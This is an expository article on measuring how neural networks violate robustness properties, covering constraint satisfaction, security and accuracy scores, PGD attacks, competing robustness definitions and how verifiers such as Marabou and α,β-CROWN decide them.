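# Measuring how far a neural network violates a robustness property: existence, attack cost and violation frequency

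## Three questions about a network that fails a robustness property

A robustness property requires a neural network's output to meet a given condition for every input in a given region. In image recognition, the standard example is that no small change to a picture of a handwritten 7 may turn the network's answer into a 9. Networks that learn only from data often fail such properties, including networks that label ordinary test pictures almost without error. When a network fails, one can ask whether any violating input exists, how hard an attacker must work to find one, or how often an ordinary user meets one. The answers can differ greatly for the same network, so a reader who mistakes one for another can badly misjudge the network.

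### Regions and conditions

Here, a neural network is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^m\to\mathbb{R}^n$ that takes $m$ numbers and returns $n$ numbers. For example, a classifier for MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, takes the brightness of each pixel in a 28 × 28 picture, so $m=784$, with every value between 0 and 1. It returns ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. Training sets the constants inside $f$, called the weights. Everything below concerns $f$ after training, when the weights are fixed.

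A perturbation is a list of $m$ numbers added to the input. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for Vehicle, a language for specifying properties of networks, gives the classic example. A network labels a picture as a 0 with high confidence, but labels it a 5 after a perturbation that leaves the digit plainly a 0 to the human eye. Christian Szegedy and his co-authors made this effect famous in 2013.

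Calling a perturbation small requires a way to measure it. The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can differ greatly in 784 dimensions. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 moves the picture by 0.1 in L∞ but by $0.1\times\sqrt{784}=2.8$ in L2. Turning only one pixel from black to fully white moves it by 1 in both, and 1 is the largest L∞ distance possible between two valid pictures. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which uses both distances, warns that no distance is a perfect measure of similarity as people perceive it.

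Now fix a distance, an input $\hat{x}$ and a radius $\varepsilon$. The ε-ball around $\hat{x}$ is the set of all inputs within that radius:

$$B(\hat{x},\varepsilon)=\{x\in\mathbb{R}^m : |x-\hat{x}|\le\varepsilon\}$$

Under L∞ this "ball" is a cube, since each pixel can move up or down by $\varepsilon$ independently of the others, and Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) call it an ε-cube in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*. They also trim the cube to valid pictures, because a pixel at 0.95 cannot rise by 0.1. The radius is a free choice and varies widely. The example run in the Vehicle tutorial uses $\varepsilon=0.005$ on MNIST, while Flinkow and colleagues use $\varepsilon=0.3$, sixty times as much, so a robustness score means very little without its $\varepsilon$ and its distance.

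With the ball in place, the property takes the form

$$\forall x\in B(\hat{x},\varepsilon):\ P(x)$$

or, in words, "for all $x$ in the ball, condition $P$ holds at $x$". For digits, $P(x)$ might be "the true digit has the highest score in $f(x)$", though there are several rival choices. A violation, or counterexample, is a point of the ball at which $P$ fails. The hard part is the "for all". The ball contains infinitely many inputs (on a real computer finitely many, but far too many to list), and a single violation among them makes the whole statement false. Ordinary test accuracy concerns only the centres of the balls.

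The region need not surround a data point. Flinkow and colleagues give the example of ACAS Xu, an experimental family of networks for avoiding mid-air collisions. One of its properties covers every situation in which the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. Throughout that box of sensor readings, the network must never rank "clear of conflict" as the worst advice. The scores below are averages over many balls, but their definitions also work for regions of other shapes.

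### The three questions and their scores

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021; Computer Aided Verification conference, 2022), Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues ask three questions about a network and its property, which they call a constraint. Does the constraint hold? If it does not, how easily can an attacker find a violation, and how often does the average user encounter one?

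They gave each question a score. All the formulas use a finite set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$, whose size is $|\mathcal{X}|$, and an indicator $\mathbb{I}$, which equals 1 when the statement in its subscript is true and 0 when it is false. Constraint satisfaction, for the question of existence, is

$$\mathrm{CSat}(\mathcal{X})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbb{I}_{\forall x\in B(\hat{x},\varepsilon):\,P(x)}$$

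CSat gives each input a 1 if every point in the ball around it meets the condition and a 0 if even one point does not, then averages these values. With 200 inputs, a CSat of 1.5% means that three of the 200 balls are free of violations. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent form in which each term is the smallest value that the indicator of $P(x)$ takes anywhere in the ball. This form shows that CSat is a worst-case score, since a single violation makes the term for the whole ball 0. It also shows why CSat is hard to compute, because no finite sample of points can establish that a ball is free of violations, and so each 1 requires a proof.

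Constraint security, for the question of attack cost, is

$$\mathrm{CSec}(\mathcal{X})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\mathbb{I}_{P(A(\hat{x}))}$$

Here $A$ is an attack, a procedure that starts from $\hat{x}$ and returns one point of the ball, $A(\hat{x})$, as its best attempt at a violation. The constraint security score is the fraction of inputs for which the condition holds at the point the attack returns. In the 2026 restatement by Flinkow and colleagues, the attack may return several points, and an input counts toward the score only if none of them is a violation. Under both definitions the score depends on the attack as well as the network, so a longer search or a different starting point may change the score of the same network.

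Constraint accuracy, for the question of frequency, is

$$\mathrm{CAcc}(\mathcal{X})=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{\hat{x}\in\mathcal{X}}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S(\hat{x},n)}\mathbb{I}_{P(x)}\right)$$

where $S(\hat{x},n)$ is a set of $n$ points that one draws uniformly at random from the ball. Read aloud: for each input, draw $n$ random points from its ball and take the share that meets the condition, then average those shares over all the inputs. If $p(\hat{x})$ is the violation rate, the probability that one random draw from the ball around $\hat{x}$ is a violation, then CAcc is an estimate of 1 minus the average of $p$. In this score a ball with one rare violation counts almost as much as a clean one, whereas in CSat it counts for nothing. Flinkow and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, draw a single point per test input ($n=1$). That still gives a fair estimate of the average but almost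 no information about any one ball. The uniform draw is of course a stand-in for the "average user", whose inputs may look nothing like uniform noise.

Two details in the papers may confuse readers. Casadio and colleagues define $\mathcal{X}$ as the training set, but their constraint satisfaction results come from 200 images in the test sets. The 2026 restatement defines $\mathcal{X}$ as the test set, which makes more sense. The term "constraint accuracy" also has an earlier meaning. The developers of DL2, an older system for training networks with logical constraints, used it for what is called constraint security here. Casadio and colleagues changed the name because they thought "accuracy" was a poor word for the result of an attack.

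### Projected gradient descent

For $A$, Casadio and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard search that follows a network's derivatives towards a violation. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the output gets closer to breaking the condition or breaks it by more. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each input coordinate rises. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the step as, in the present notation, $x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L(x^t))\right)$. Each coordinate moves by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then returns a point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. Under L∞ the projection clips each coordinate, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a pixel that began at 0.50 and has reached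 0.61 goes back to 0.60. The attack raises the loss, and the "descent" in its name is on the negative of the loss. The formula in Casadio and colleagues starts the search at $\hat{x}$ itself, while Mądry and colleagues restarted it from many uniformly random points to explore a large part of the ball.

### A network with one input

The choice of starting point sounds like a technicality, but in a network small enough to check by hand it decides the whole score. The network has one input $x$, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron applies ReLU, the function $\max(z,0)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0:

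$$f(x)=c-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=c-|x|$$

At $x=0.5$ the two neurons output 0.5 and 0, and at $x=-0.5$ they output 0 and 0.5. In both cases $f(x)=c-0.5$, and the graph is a tent with its peak at 0. The output represents a safety margin, and the property $P(x)$ is that this margin is not negative, $f(x)\ge 0$. The test set contains only the input $\hat{x}=0$, and $\varepsilon=1$, so the ball is the interval from −1 to 1. (In one dimension L2 and L∞ coincide.) In this example, $c=0.9$.

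At $x=0.95$ the margin is −0.05, so a violation exists. The only ball in the test set contains a violation, and CSat is 0%.

The violations are the points with $|x|>0.9$, which form two strips of length 0.1 at the ends of an interval of length 2. A uniform draw therefore hits a violation with probability $p=0.1$, so CAcc is 90% for very large $n$. With 100 draws, the measured value would typically be off by about three percentage points.

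PGD with the loss $-f(x)$ searches for points with a lower margin. The derivative of this loss is $\mathrm{ReLU}'(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}'(-x)$, which is 1 to the right of 0 and −1 to the left, so each step moves the point outwards, towards the violations. ReLU has no derivative at 0, so software must use some chosen slope there. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that any value from 0 to 1 is a valid choice (a "subgradient"). TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0. PyTorch's documented rule is to use the subgradient of smallest norm where a function is convex, which is 0 for ReLU.

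If the attack starts at the centre, $x=0$, the gradient is $0-0=0$. Its sign is also 0, so every step has length 0 and the search never moves. The margin at $x=0$ is 0.9, so the condition holds and CSec is 100%.

The gradient is zero whatever common slope $s$ the convention gives both neurons at 0, because $s-s=0$. The tent falls equally on both sides of its peak, and the two slopes cancel. The same problem occurs in larger networks. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes how an attack that only follows the gradient stops wherever the gradient is zero, whether or not it has reached a maximum of the loss. Here it stops at the point of the ball where the loss is lowest.

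Because computers round, the input to a ReLU deep inside a network can land exactly on the corner at 0. Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a small MNIST network and checked whether changing the slope at 0 from 0 to 1 altered any of the computed gradients. It did for 40% of the sets in 32-bit arithmetic and for none in 64-bit arithmetic. These were gradients with respect to the weights, so the 40% figure carries over only loosely to attacks on inputs, but exact zeros do occur.

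Moving the start slightly flips the score. From $x=0.3$ with steps of $\alpha=0.1$, the margin falls from 0.6 to 0 in six steps, and the seventh step reaches $x=1$, where the margin is −0.1. The projection then keeps the point at 1. Every start other than 0 leads to one end of the interval within ten steps, and a uniformly random start is exactly 0 with probability zero, so CSec is 0% with a random start.

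The height of the tent can vary too. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, violations fill a share $1-c$ of the interval, so CAcc is simply $c$:

| Score | $c=0.5$ | $c=0.9$ | $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSat | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| CAcc | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| CSec, start at the centre | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CSec, random start | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At $c=1$ the margin reaches zero at the two ends of the interval but never goes below it, so no violations remain. CSat jumps from 0% to 100% at that point, while CAcc rises to 100% gradually. The attack from the centre gives the same result in every column, even the one where half of all inputs are violations.

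With $c=0.9$, the same network has scored 0%, 90%, 100% and 0%. Each figure is correct for its own question, but the 100% measures only whether gradient steps from the exact centre reach a violation.

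## What counts as a violation

CSat, CSec and CAcc are all defined relative to a condition $P$, so changing $P$ can change every score of the same network on the same balls. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) splits the definition of a failure into three requirements. The input must be admissible, it must be close enough to the original, and the network must respond to it in the way the attacker wants. The first two requirements fix the region. The third is the opposite of $P$, and people disagree about what it should be even for simple image classifiers.

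### Four conditions for a classifier

Casadio and colleagues compare four conditions, which they trace to different ways of training networks for robustness. Let $y$ be the true class of $\hat{x}$, and $f_y(x)$ the network's score for that class at $x$. Each condition must hold at every $x$ in the ball $B(\hat{x},\varepsilon)$.

Classification robustness, CR(ε), requires the true class to keep the highest score:

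$$\arg\max_i f_i(x)=y$$

Engineers implicitly aim for this when they add altered copies of training pictures and leave the labels unchanged. CR is hard to train for directly, because the winning class stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The developers of DL2 therefore used a substitute, strong classification robustness or SCR(ε, η), which requires the score of the true class to stay above a fixed threshold:

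$$f_y(x)>\eta$$

They set $\eta=0.52$.

Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ), ignores classes and limits how far the whole output may move from its value at the centre:

$$\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|\le\delta$$

Casadio and colleagues connect SR with adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst inputs an attack can find in each ball. The connection is loose because the usual loss in adversarial training compares the output with the true label.

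Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L), makes the allowance proportional to the distance from the centre:

$$\|f(x)-f(\hat{x})\|\le L\,|x-\hat{x}|$$

The choice of definition changes which points count as violations for the one-input network from the previous section, $f(x)=c-|x|$ with $\hat{x}=0$ and $\varepsilon=1$. Its output at $x$ differs from its output at the centre by exactly $|x|$. Under SR with $\delta=0.5$, the points with $|x|>0.5$ are violations, and they make up half the interval. Under LR with $L=0.5$, every point except the centre is a violation, because $|x|$ always exceeds $0.5|x|$ there. Neither result depends on $c$. At $c=1$ the safety margin never goes below zero, so the original property holds everywhere, yet CAcc is 50% for this SR condition and 0% for this LR condition.

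### Which conditions imply which

$LR(\varepsilon, L)$ implies $SR(\varepsilon, L\varepsilon)$. Every point $x$ in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of the centre $\hat{x}$, so an output that changes by at most $L|x-\hat{x}|$ changes by at most $L\varepsilon$.

The reverse does not hold, and Casadio and colleagues add that some models satisfy SR but do not satisfy LR for any $L$. This can happen for functions in general. For example, $\sqrt{|x|}$ never changes by more than 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, but between $x=0$ and $x=0.0001$ it changes by 0.01, a hundred times the distance, and the ratio grows without limit closer to 0. A ReLU network cannot behave this way because its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces and so has a steepest slope. LR holds for any $L$ at least that large. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) note that ReLU networks are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that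 a single finite $L$ works for the whole input space. For these networks, the only open question is whether LR holds for the chosen $L$.

A safe value of $L$ is easy to obtain but may be far too large. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) derives such values from the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so the network can stretch a distance by at most the product of these factors over all layers.

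SCR implies CR if the outputs are probabilities and $\eta$ is above 0.5. The probabilities add up to 1, so a class with more than half of the total must have a higher probability than every other class. With $\eta=0.35$ the implication fails, because the true class could have 40% and another class 45%. CR does not imply SCR when $\eta$ is above 0.5, since the true class can rank first with 45% against 30% and 25%.

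Many networks in verification experiments do not output probabilities. Casadio and colleagues left out the softmax function, which turns raw scores into probabilities, because verifiers such as Marabou could not handle its exponentials, and they clamped each score to between −100 and 100. On raw scores, neither condition implies the other. A true class that scores 1 passes a threshold of 0.52 even if a rival scores 3, and one that scores −1 fails it even if every rival scores −5.

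This explains why the papers seem to contradict each other. Flinkow and colleagues (2026), who also use raw scores, call CR the stronger condition because SCR limits only one score and does not prevent the label from changing. With raw scores, neither condition implies the other, but SCR seems much easier to satisfy. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, the networks they trained for SCR with their own method satisfied it on 99.0% of the tested images, while networks trained the same way for CR satisfied CR on 23.2%. The CR radius was 0.2. The paper gives the SCR radius as 0.2 in its list of settings but 0.1 in its table of results, so part of the gap may come from using a smaller ball for SCR.

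### Images on which the network is unsure

Neither SR nor CR implies the other, even when the outputs are probabilities. Casadio and colleagues show this with two pictures of a 7, one that the network classifies correctly with 85% confidence and one for which it gives 7 only a slightly higher probability than 9. The table assumes that $\delta$ is ten percentage points and that the remaining probability goes to 9.

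| Confidence in "7", before → after | SR | CR |
|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | holds | holds |
| 85% → 45% | broken | broken |
| 51% → 91% | broken | holds |
| 51% → 49% | holds | broken |

The conditions give the same result for the clear picture but different results for the doubtful one. Casadio and colleagues regard the jump to 91% as a fault that CR misses, and the slip to 49% as a false alarm. That judgement seems to depend on how people use the output. If a machine sorts letters by the most probable digit, the slip to 49% will send a letter to the wrong town, while the jump to 91% will have no effect on the sorting. Someone who uses the percentages to set doubtful cases aside for review has more reason to worry about the jump.

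They also object more generally to CR and SCR. The class has to change somewhere between a typical 7 and a typical 9, and any ball that crosses this boundary contains a violation of CR. On some datasets, CR is even self-contradictory. If two pictures with different labels differ by at most 0.2 in every pixel, their L∞ balls of radius 0.1 overlap, and CR requires two different answers at every shared point. SR and LR can be required around every plausible input without this problem. Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding CR and SCR, though they concede that most datasets give each picture a single label and that their pictures usually lie away from the boundaries. However, CR is the easiest of the four to interpret, because it doesn't require choosing a second number. For LR, someone must decide what it means for output probabilities to move at most, say, twice as far as the pixels.

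The true class's margin over its rivals connects the two families. Suppose this margin is at least $M$ at $\hat{x}$. Under SR with the L∞ distance on outputs, the true class can lose at most $\delta$ and a rival can gain at most $\delta$, so the predicted class cannot change if $M>2\delta$. Under LR the margin shrinks by at most $2L|x-\hat{x}|$, so the class cannot change at any distance below $M/(2L)$. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) gives the corresponding bound for other distances, which is $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ for L2. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, also bases its guarantees on this margin. Such a safe radius is called a certificate, and computing it takes one run of the network once $L$ is known.

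### The four conditions in an experiment

Casadio and colleagues tested these relations on Fashion-MNIST and on a reduced version of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) with ten kinds of sign. For each dataset they trained a baseline network on labels alone and three more with an added penalty for breaking SCR, SR or LR. Each network had a single hidden layer of 30 ReLU neurons, few enough for Marabou, a complete verifier, to cope with. They ran Marabou on the balls around 200 test images, with $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=10$, $L=10$ and L∞ distances. The table gives CSat for CR and SR:

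| Trained for | Fashion-MNIST: CR | Fashion-MNIST: SR | GTSRB: CR | GTSRB: SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| SCR | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| SR | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| LR | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

CSat for LR was 0% for all eight networks, including the two trained for LR. The Fashion-MNIST network trained for LR scored 100% for SR, 34% for CR and 0% for LR.

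The LR condition, which scored 0%, was much stricter than the SR condition, which scored 100%. By the rule above, LR with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $L=10$ implies SR with $\delta=1$, while the experiment used SR with $\delta=10$. LR therefore allowed a tenth as much movement as SR at the edge of the ball, and even less closer to the centre. LR also tightly limits the slopes at $\hat{x}$. If all 784 pixels move by a tiny amount $t$, each in its worst direction, a score changes by $t$ times the sum of its absolute slopes. LR with $L=10$ limits that sum to 10, or about 0.013 per pixel on average. The zeros may also include undecided cases, not just actual violations. Casadio and colleagues write that LR is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, and their table doesn't list undecided cases separately.

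The network satisfied SR around all 200 images (100%) but CR around only 68 (34%). The results differ because, with $\delta=10$, SR guarantees that the true class keeps the highest score only if it leads by more than 20 on a scale from −100 to 100. On any of the other 132 images where CR actually fails, the true class led by 20 or less, or was not ahead at all.

The scale of the scores matters here too. A network whose scores all lie between −5 and 5 satisfies SR with $\delta=10$ on every image, even if its answers are erratic. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the predicted classes, and therefore CR, unchanged, but makes SR much easier to satisfy. Training for LR may well shrink the scores, and the published figures do not show how much of the 100% comes from that.

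Casadio and colleagues recommend training for LR in order to verify SR, since the networks trained for LR did better on SR than those trained for SR itself (100% against 65.8%, and 97% against 24%). The differences are large. But the LR penalty demanded at least a tenfold tighter output than the SR penalty, and a network trained for SR with $\delta=1$ would have been a fairer comparison. (The 65.8% cannot be a share of exactly 200 images, each of which counts for half a point. It would fit 131 out of 199.)

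They also report that training for SCR improved CR, though by much less, from three images to four on Fashion-MNIST and from one to two on GTSRB. These changes are too small to support any conclusion. The proof that SCR implies CR also does not apply to these networks, because they output clamped scores.

### The true label or the network's own answer

CR compares the network's answer with the true label. Much of the verification literature compares it with the network's own answer at the centre:

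$$\arg\max_i f_i(x)=\arg\max_i f_i(\hat{x})$$

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), for example, defines local robustness this way. The two versions agree on every image that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies $\hat{x}$, then $\hat{x}$ violates the true-label version at distance zero, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The own-answer version still counts the network as robust at $\hat{x}$ if it gives the same wrong answer for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $\hat{x}$.

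So true-label CR holds around an image exactly when own-answer CR holds and the network classifies the image correctly. True-label CSat can therefore never exceed ordinary accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a useless network that labels every input a coat has an own-answer CSat of 100% and a true-label CSat of 10%. If its output scores are also the same for every input, it satisfies SR and LR perfectly too, because both compare the output with the network's own output at the centre.

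For training, Casadio and colleagues prefer to define the property by the network's own output rather than the true label. Their loss has one weight for accuracy and another for the property. A property that refers to the true label also penalises a network that is steady but wrong, so the second weight partly rewards accuracy. They add that SCR cannot be changed to use the network's own class, because finding that class requires the argmax that SCR was designed to avoid. This is less of a problem after training, when one can compute the class at $\hat{x}$ once and treat it as a constant.

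For evaluation, either version works if the report specifies which one it uses and gives the ordinary accuracy next to it. The name alone is not enough, because papers use similar names for different properties. Casadio and colleagues use "standard robustness" for the limit on output movement, while Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, use "standard local robustness" for own-answer CR. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on certified networks, warns that different communities do not use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" consistently.

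### Regions other than balls

A single radius makes sense for pixels, which all share one scale. It makes little sense for an aircraft controller whose inputs include feet, angles and feet per second. The natural region there is a box, or hyper-rectangle, with its own lower limit $l_i$ and upper limit $u_i$ for each input:

$$H(l,u)=\{x\in\mathbb{R}^m : l_i\le x_i\le u_i \text{ for every } i\}$$

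The L∞ ball is the special case of a box with $l_i=\hat{x}_i-\varepsilon$ and $u_i=\hat{x}_i+\varepsilon$. In general, a box around a data point can have a different width in each dimension. The ACAS Xu networks have ten properties whose boxes are not defined around a data point, including the one about a distant, slow intruder.

The conditions for controllers also look different. An ACAS Xu network scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The highest score marks the worst advice. The property for the distant intruder requires the COC score to be lower than at least one of the others:

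$$y_{COC}<y_{WL}\ \lor\ y_{COC}<y_{WR}\ \lor\ y_{COC}<y_{SL}\ \lor\ y_{COC}<y_{SR}$$

where $\lor$ means "or". The condition leaves the choice of manoeuvre open. Flinkow and colleagues (2025) consider this typical of controllers, for which engineers want to rule out dangerous actions without prescribing the right one in every situation. There is no central input here, hence no true label and no $f(\hat{x})$ for comparison, and SR and LR in the form above have nothing to refer to. With just one region to check, CSat can only be 0% or 100%.

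Boxes are also limited because the bounds on each input must be constant. Flinkow and colleagues study a controller for a gliding drone that should follow the line $y=-x$, and some of its properties apply only when the drone is above that line. Whether a height is above the line depends on the horizontal position, so a box can't match that region exactly. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains a given set of points, could follow such shapes more closely but would take a lot of computation.

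A condition for a classifier can also permit some misclassifications. In the 2026 paper, Flinkow and colleagues test a rule for Fashion-MNIST under which the true class of a garment must outscore every kind of footwear, and the true class of a piece of footwear must outscore every kind of garment. The network may misclassify a coat as a shirt under this rule, but not as a sneaker. Every violation of the rule also violates CR, but the rule permits many violations of CR.

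### Violations with low confidence

Afzal and colleagues weaken own-answer CR in a different way, by ignoring changes of class in which the network has little confidence in its new answer. Write $\hat{f}(x)$ for the network's answer at $x$ and $\mathrm{Conf}(x)$ for its softmax confidence in that answer. Relaxed robustness requires, for every $x$ in the ball,

$$\mathrm{Conf}(x)<\tau\quad\text{or}\quad\hat{f}(x)=\hat{f}(\hat{x})$$

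In an example from Afzal and colleagues, a network correctly classifies a picture of a horse with 85.64% confidence. After a change of at most 16/255 per pixel, it classifies the picture as a deer, with 24.13% confidence for deer and 20.42% for horse. This violates CR, but they found that every violation around this picture had low confidence, so the network satisfied the relaxed condition with $\tau=80\%$.

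This seems reasonable if a person or a second system takes over whenever confidence is below $\tau$. Without such a fallback, the user just gets the answer "deer". A high threshold also allows large changes in confidence. With $\tau=80\%$, the slip from 51% to 49% in the earlier example doesn't count as a violation, but neither does the fall from 85% to 45%, because the 9 then has only 55%.

The paper has stricter conditions for the opposite problem, in which the class stays the same but confidence in it drops sharply. For one picture, confidence in "ship" falls from 96.17% to 22.21%, but "ship" is still the predicted class. CR and relaxed robustness both allow this. Afzal and colleagues' "strong robustness" rules it out by requiring that, if confidence at the centre is at least $\tau_1$, the class stays the same and its confidence stays above a lower limit $\tau_2$. Their smoothness condition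 requires confidence in the original class to change by less than a set amount in either direction, much like SR for a single output, so it would count the jump from 51% to 91% as a violation.

The exponentials in softmax again complicate checking any of these conditions. To establish that confidence is below $\tau$ percent, Afzal and colleagues instead check that the highest score leads the second-highest by less than $-\ln(100/\tau-1)$, which is about 1.39 for $\tau=80$. A smaller lead means that confidence is below 80%, so a proof of relaxed robustness by this route is valid. But with ten classes, their bound guarantees a confidence of only about 31% when the lead is 1.39 or more, because the other eight classes may share much of the probability. A reported violation can therefore have far less than 80% confidence, and one should recompute its softmax value before counting it.

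## Whether a violation exists

A verifier is a program that looks for the proof a ball needs to count towards CSat. It takes a network, a region and a condition, usually with a time limit, and returns a proof, a violation or no answer.

### How a verifier decides one region

A verifier starts by negating the property. "Every $x$ in the region meets $P$" is false exactly when some $x$ in the region breaks $P$, so the verifier searches for such an $x$ and proves the property by showing that none exists. To prove CR with ten classes, it must show that the true class's margin over each of the other nine is never negative in the ball.

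Many tools try a quick search before they attempt a proof. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, runs the network on a fixed number of sampled inputs, and a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple runs PGD. If the search finds a violation, the tool can skip the proof, because running the network once on that input confirms the violation.

If the search finds no violation, the verifier uses the limits of the region to bound each first-layer neuron's output, then uses those bounds to bound the second layer's outputs, and so on up to the margin. A lower bound of zero or more on the margin proves the property.

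The one-input network from the first section shows where this gets stuck. Take $c=1.5$, so that

$$f(x)=1.5-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The region is again the interval from −1 to 1, and the property is $f(x)\ge 0$. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each hidden neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1. The margin is therefore at least $1.5-1-1=-0.5$. This is inconclusive, because a violation may or may not exist when the lower bound is negative. The margin never actually falls below 0.5. It could only reach −0.5 if both neurons output 1 at the same input, which would require $x=1$ and $x=-1$ at once. The interval bound is loose because it uses the range of each neuron separately and ignores the relation between them.

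Splitting recovers it. A ReLU neuron has two cases, one for inputs above zero and one for inputs below, and is linear within each. Here both neurons switch at $x=0$, so one cut settles both:

- For $0\le x\le 1$, the margin is $1.5-x$, with a minimum of 0.5 at $x=1$.
- For $-1\le x\le 0$, the margin is $1.5+x$, with a minimum of 0.5 at $x=-1$.

The two halves cover the whole interval, so the property holds with a margin of 0.5. With $c=0.9$, the same cut gives a minimum of −0.1 at $x=1$, and running the network at that point confirms a violation.

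Larger networks need many such splits. If the bounds on a neuron's input lie wholly on one side of zero, the neuron is stable and needs no split. The verifier splits one of the unstable neurons and recomputes the bounds in both cases, which often makes other neurons stable too. It drops every case in which it can prove the margin is non-negative and splits the others again, a procedure called branch and bound. With $k$ unstable neurons there can be up to $2^k$ cases, but once every neuron in a case is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program can find the exact minimum margin. When a network has only a few inputs, it can be quicker to split the input region instead of the neurons.

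Better bounds reduce the number of splits. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies on or below the line joining its endpoints, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\le(x+1)/2$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\le(1-x)/2$. Adding the two cancels the $x$ terms, so the sum is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5. Linear bounds therefore prove the property in one pass, without the split that interval bounds needed. α,β-CROWN carries linear bounds through the network, tightens them by gradient ascent, and uses branch and bound when they are not enough.

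Flinkow and colleagues place other tools in different families. Marabou combines linear programming with SMT solving, which decides logical formulas that contain arithmetic, while NNV and PyRAT compute a set that encloses every output the region can produce. The families overlap a good deal in practice. PyRAT, for example, also uses branch and bound.

### Sound and complete

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval bounds without splitting are sound if we ignore rounding, but they are incomplete because they cannot prove the true property at $c=1.5$. Incomplete methods are attractive because they are fast.

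Suppose a program runs PGD and reports "no violation exists" whenever PGD fails to find one. Szász and colleagues point out that this program is complete, since it never rejects a region without violations. But it is also badly unsound. If PGD started from the centre of the tent, the program would approve the network with $c=0.5$, where half of all inputs are violations.

A verifier's completeness usually depends on a condition. For example, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT as giving a true or false result for ReLU networks "given enough time". The time needed can range from a second to far longer than is practical, and a complete verifier that reaches its deadline returns "unknown" like any other verifier.

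### What NP-completeness implies

The delays have a theoretical reason. Szász and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with the result that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that can be checked quickly, and here that evidence is the violation itself. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently.

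A benchmark called SAT ReLU is a concrete example of the translation. It appears in the latest edition of the annual verification competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance encodes a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $d$" that must all be true together. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables achieves this is an NP-complete problem.

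One way to build such a network uses 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b-(1-d))$$

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one neuron of this kind per clause, their sum is 0 exactly when the whole formula is true. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which would be a way of cheating, so each variable gets a penalty of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$, which is 0 at both ends and positive in between. That makes one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, the same count as in the benchmark. An input that brings both sums to 0 exists if and only if the formula has a solution.

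A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT formula. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But the theorem is about the worst case over all networks, and we can infer very little from it about any particular one. In the competition, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which had up to 100 variables, given about 100 seconds for each.

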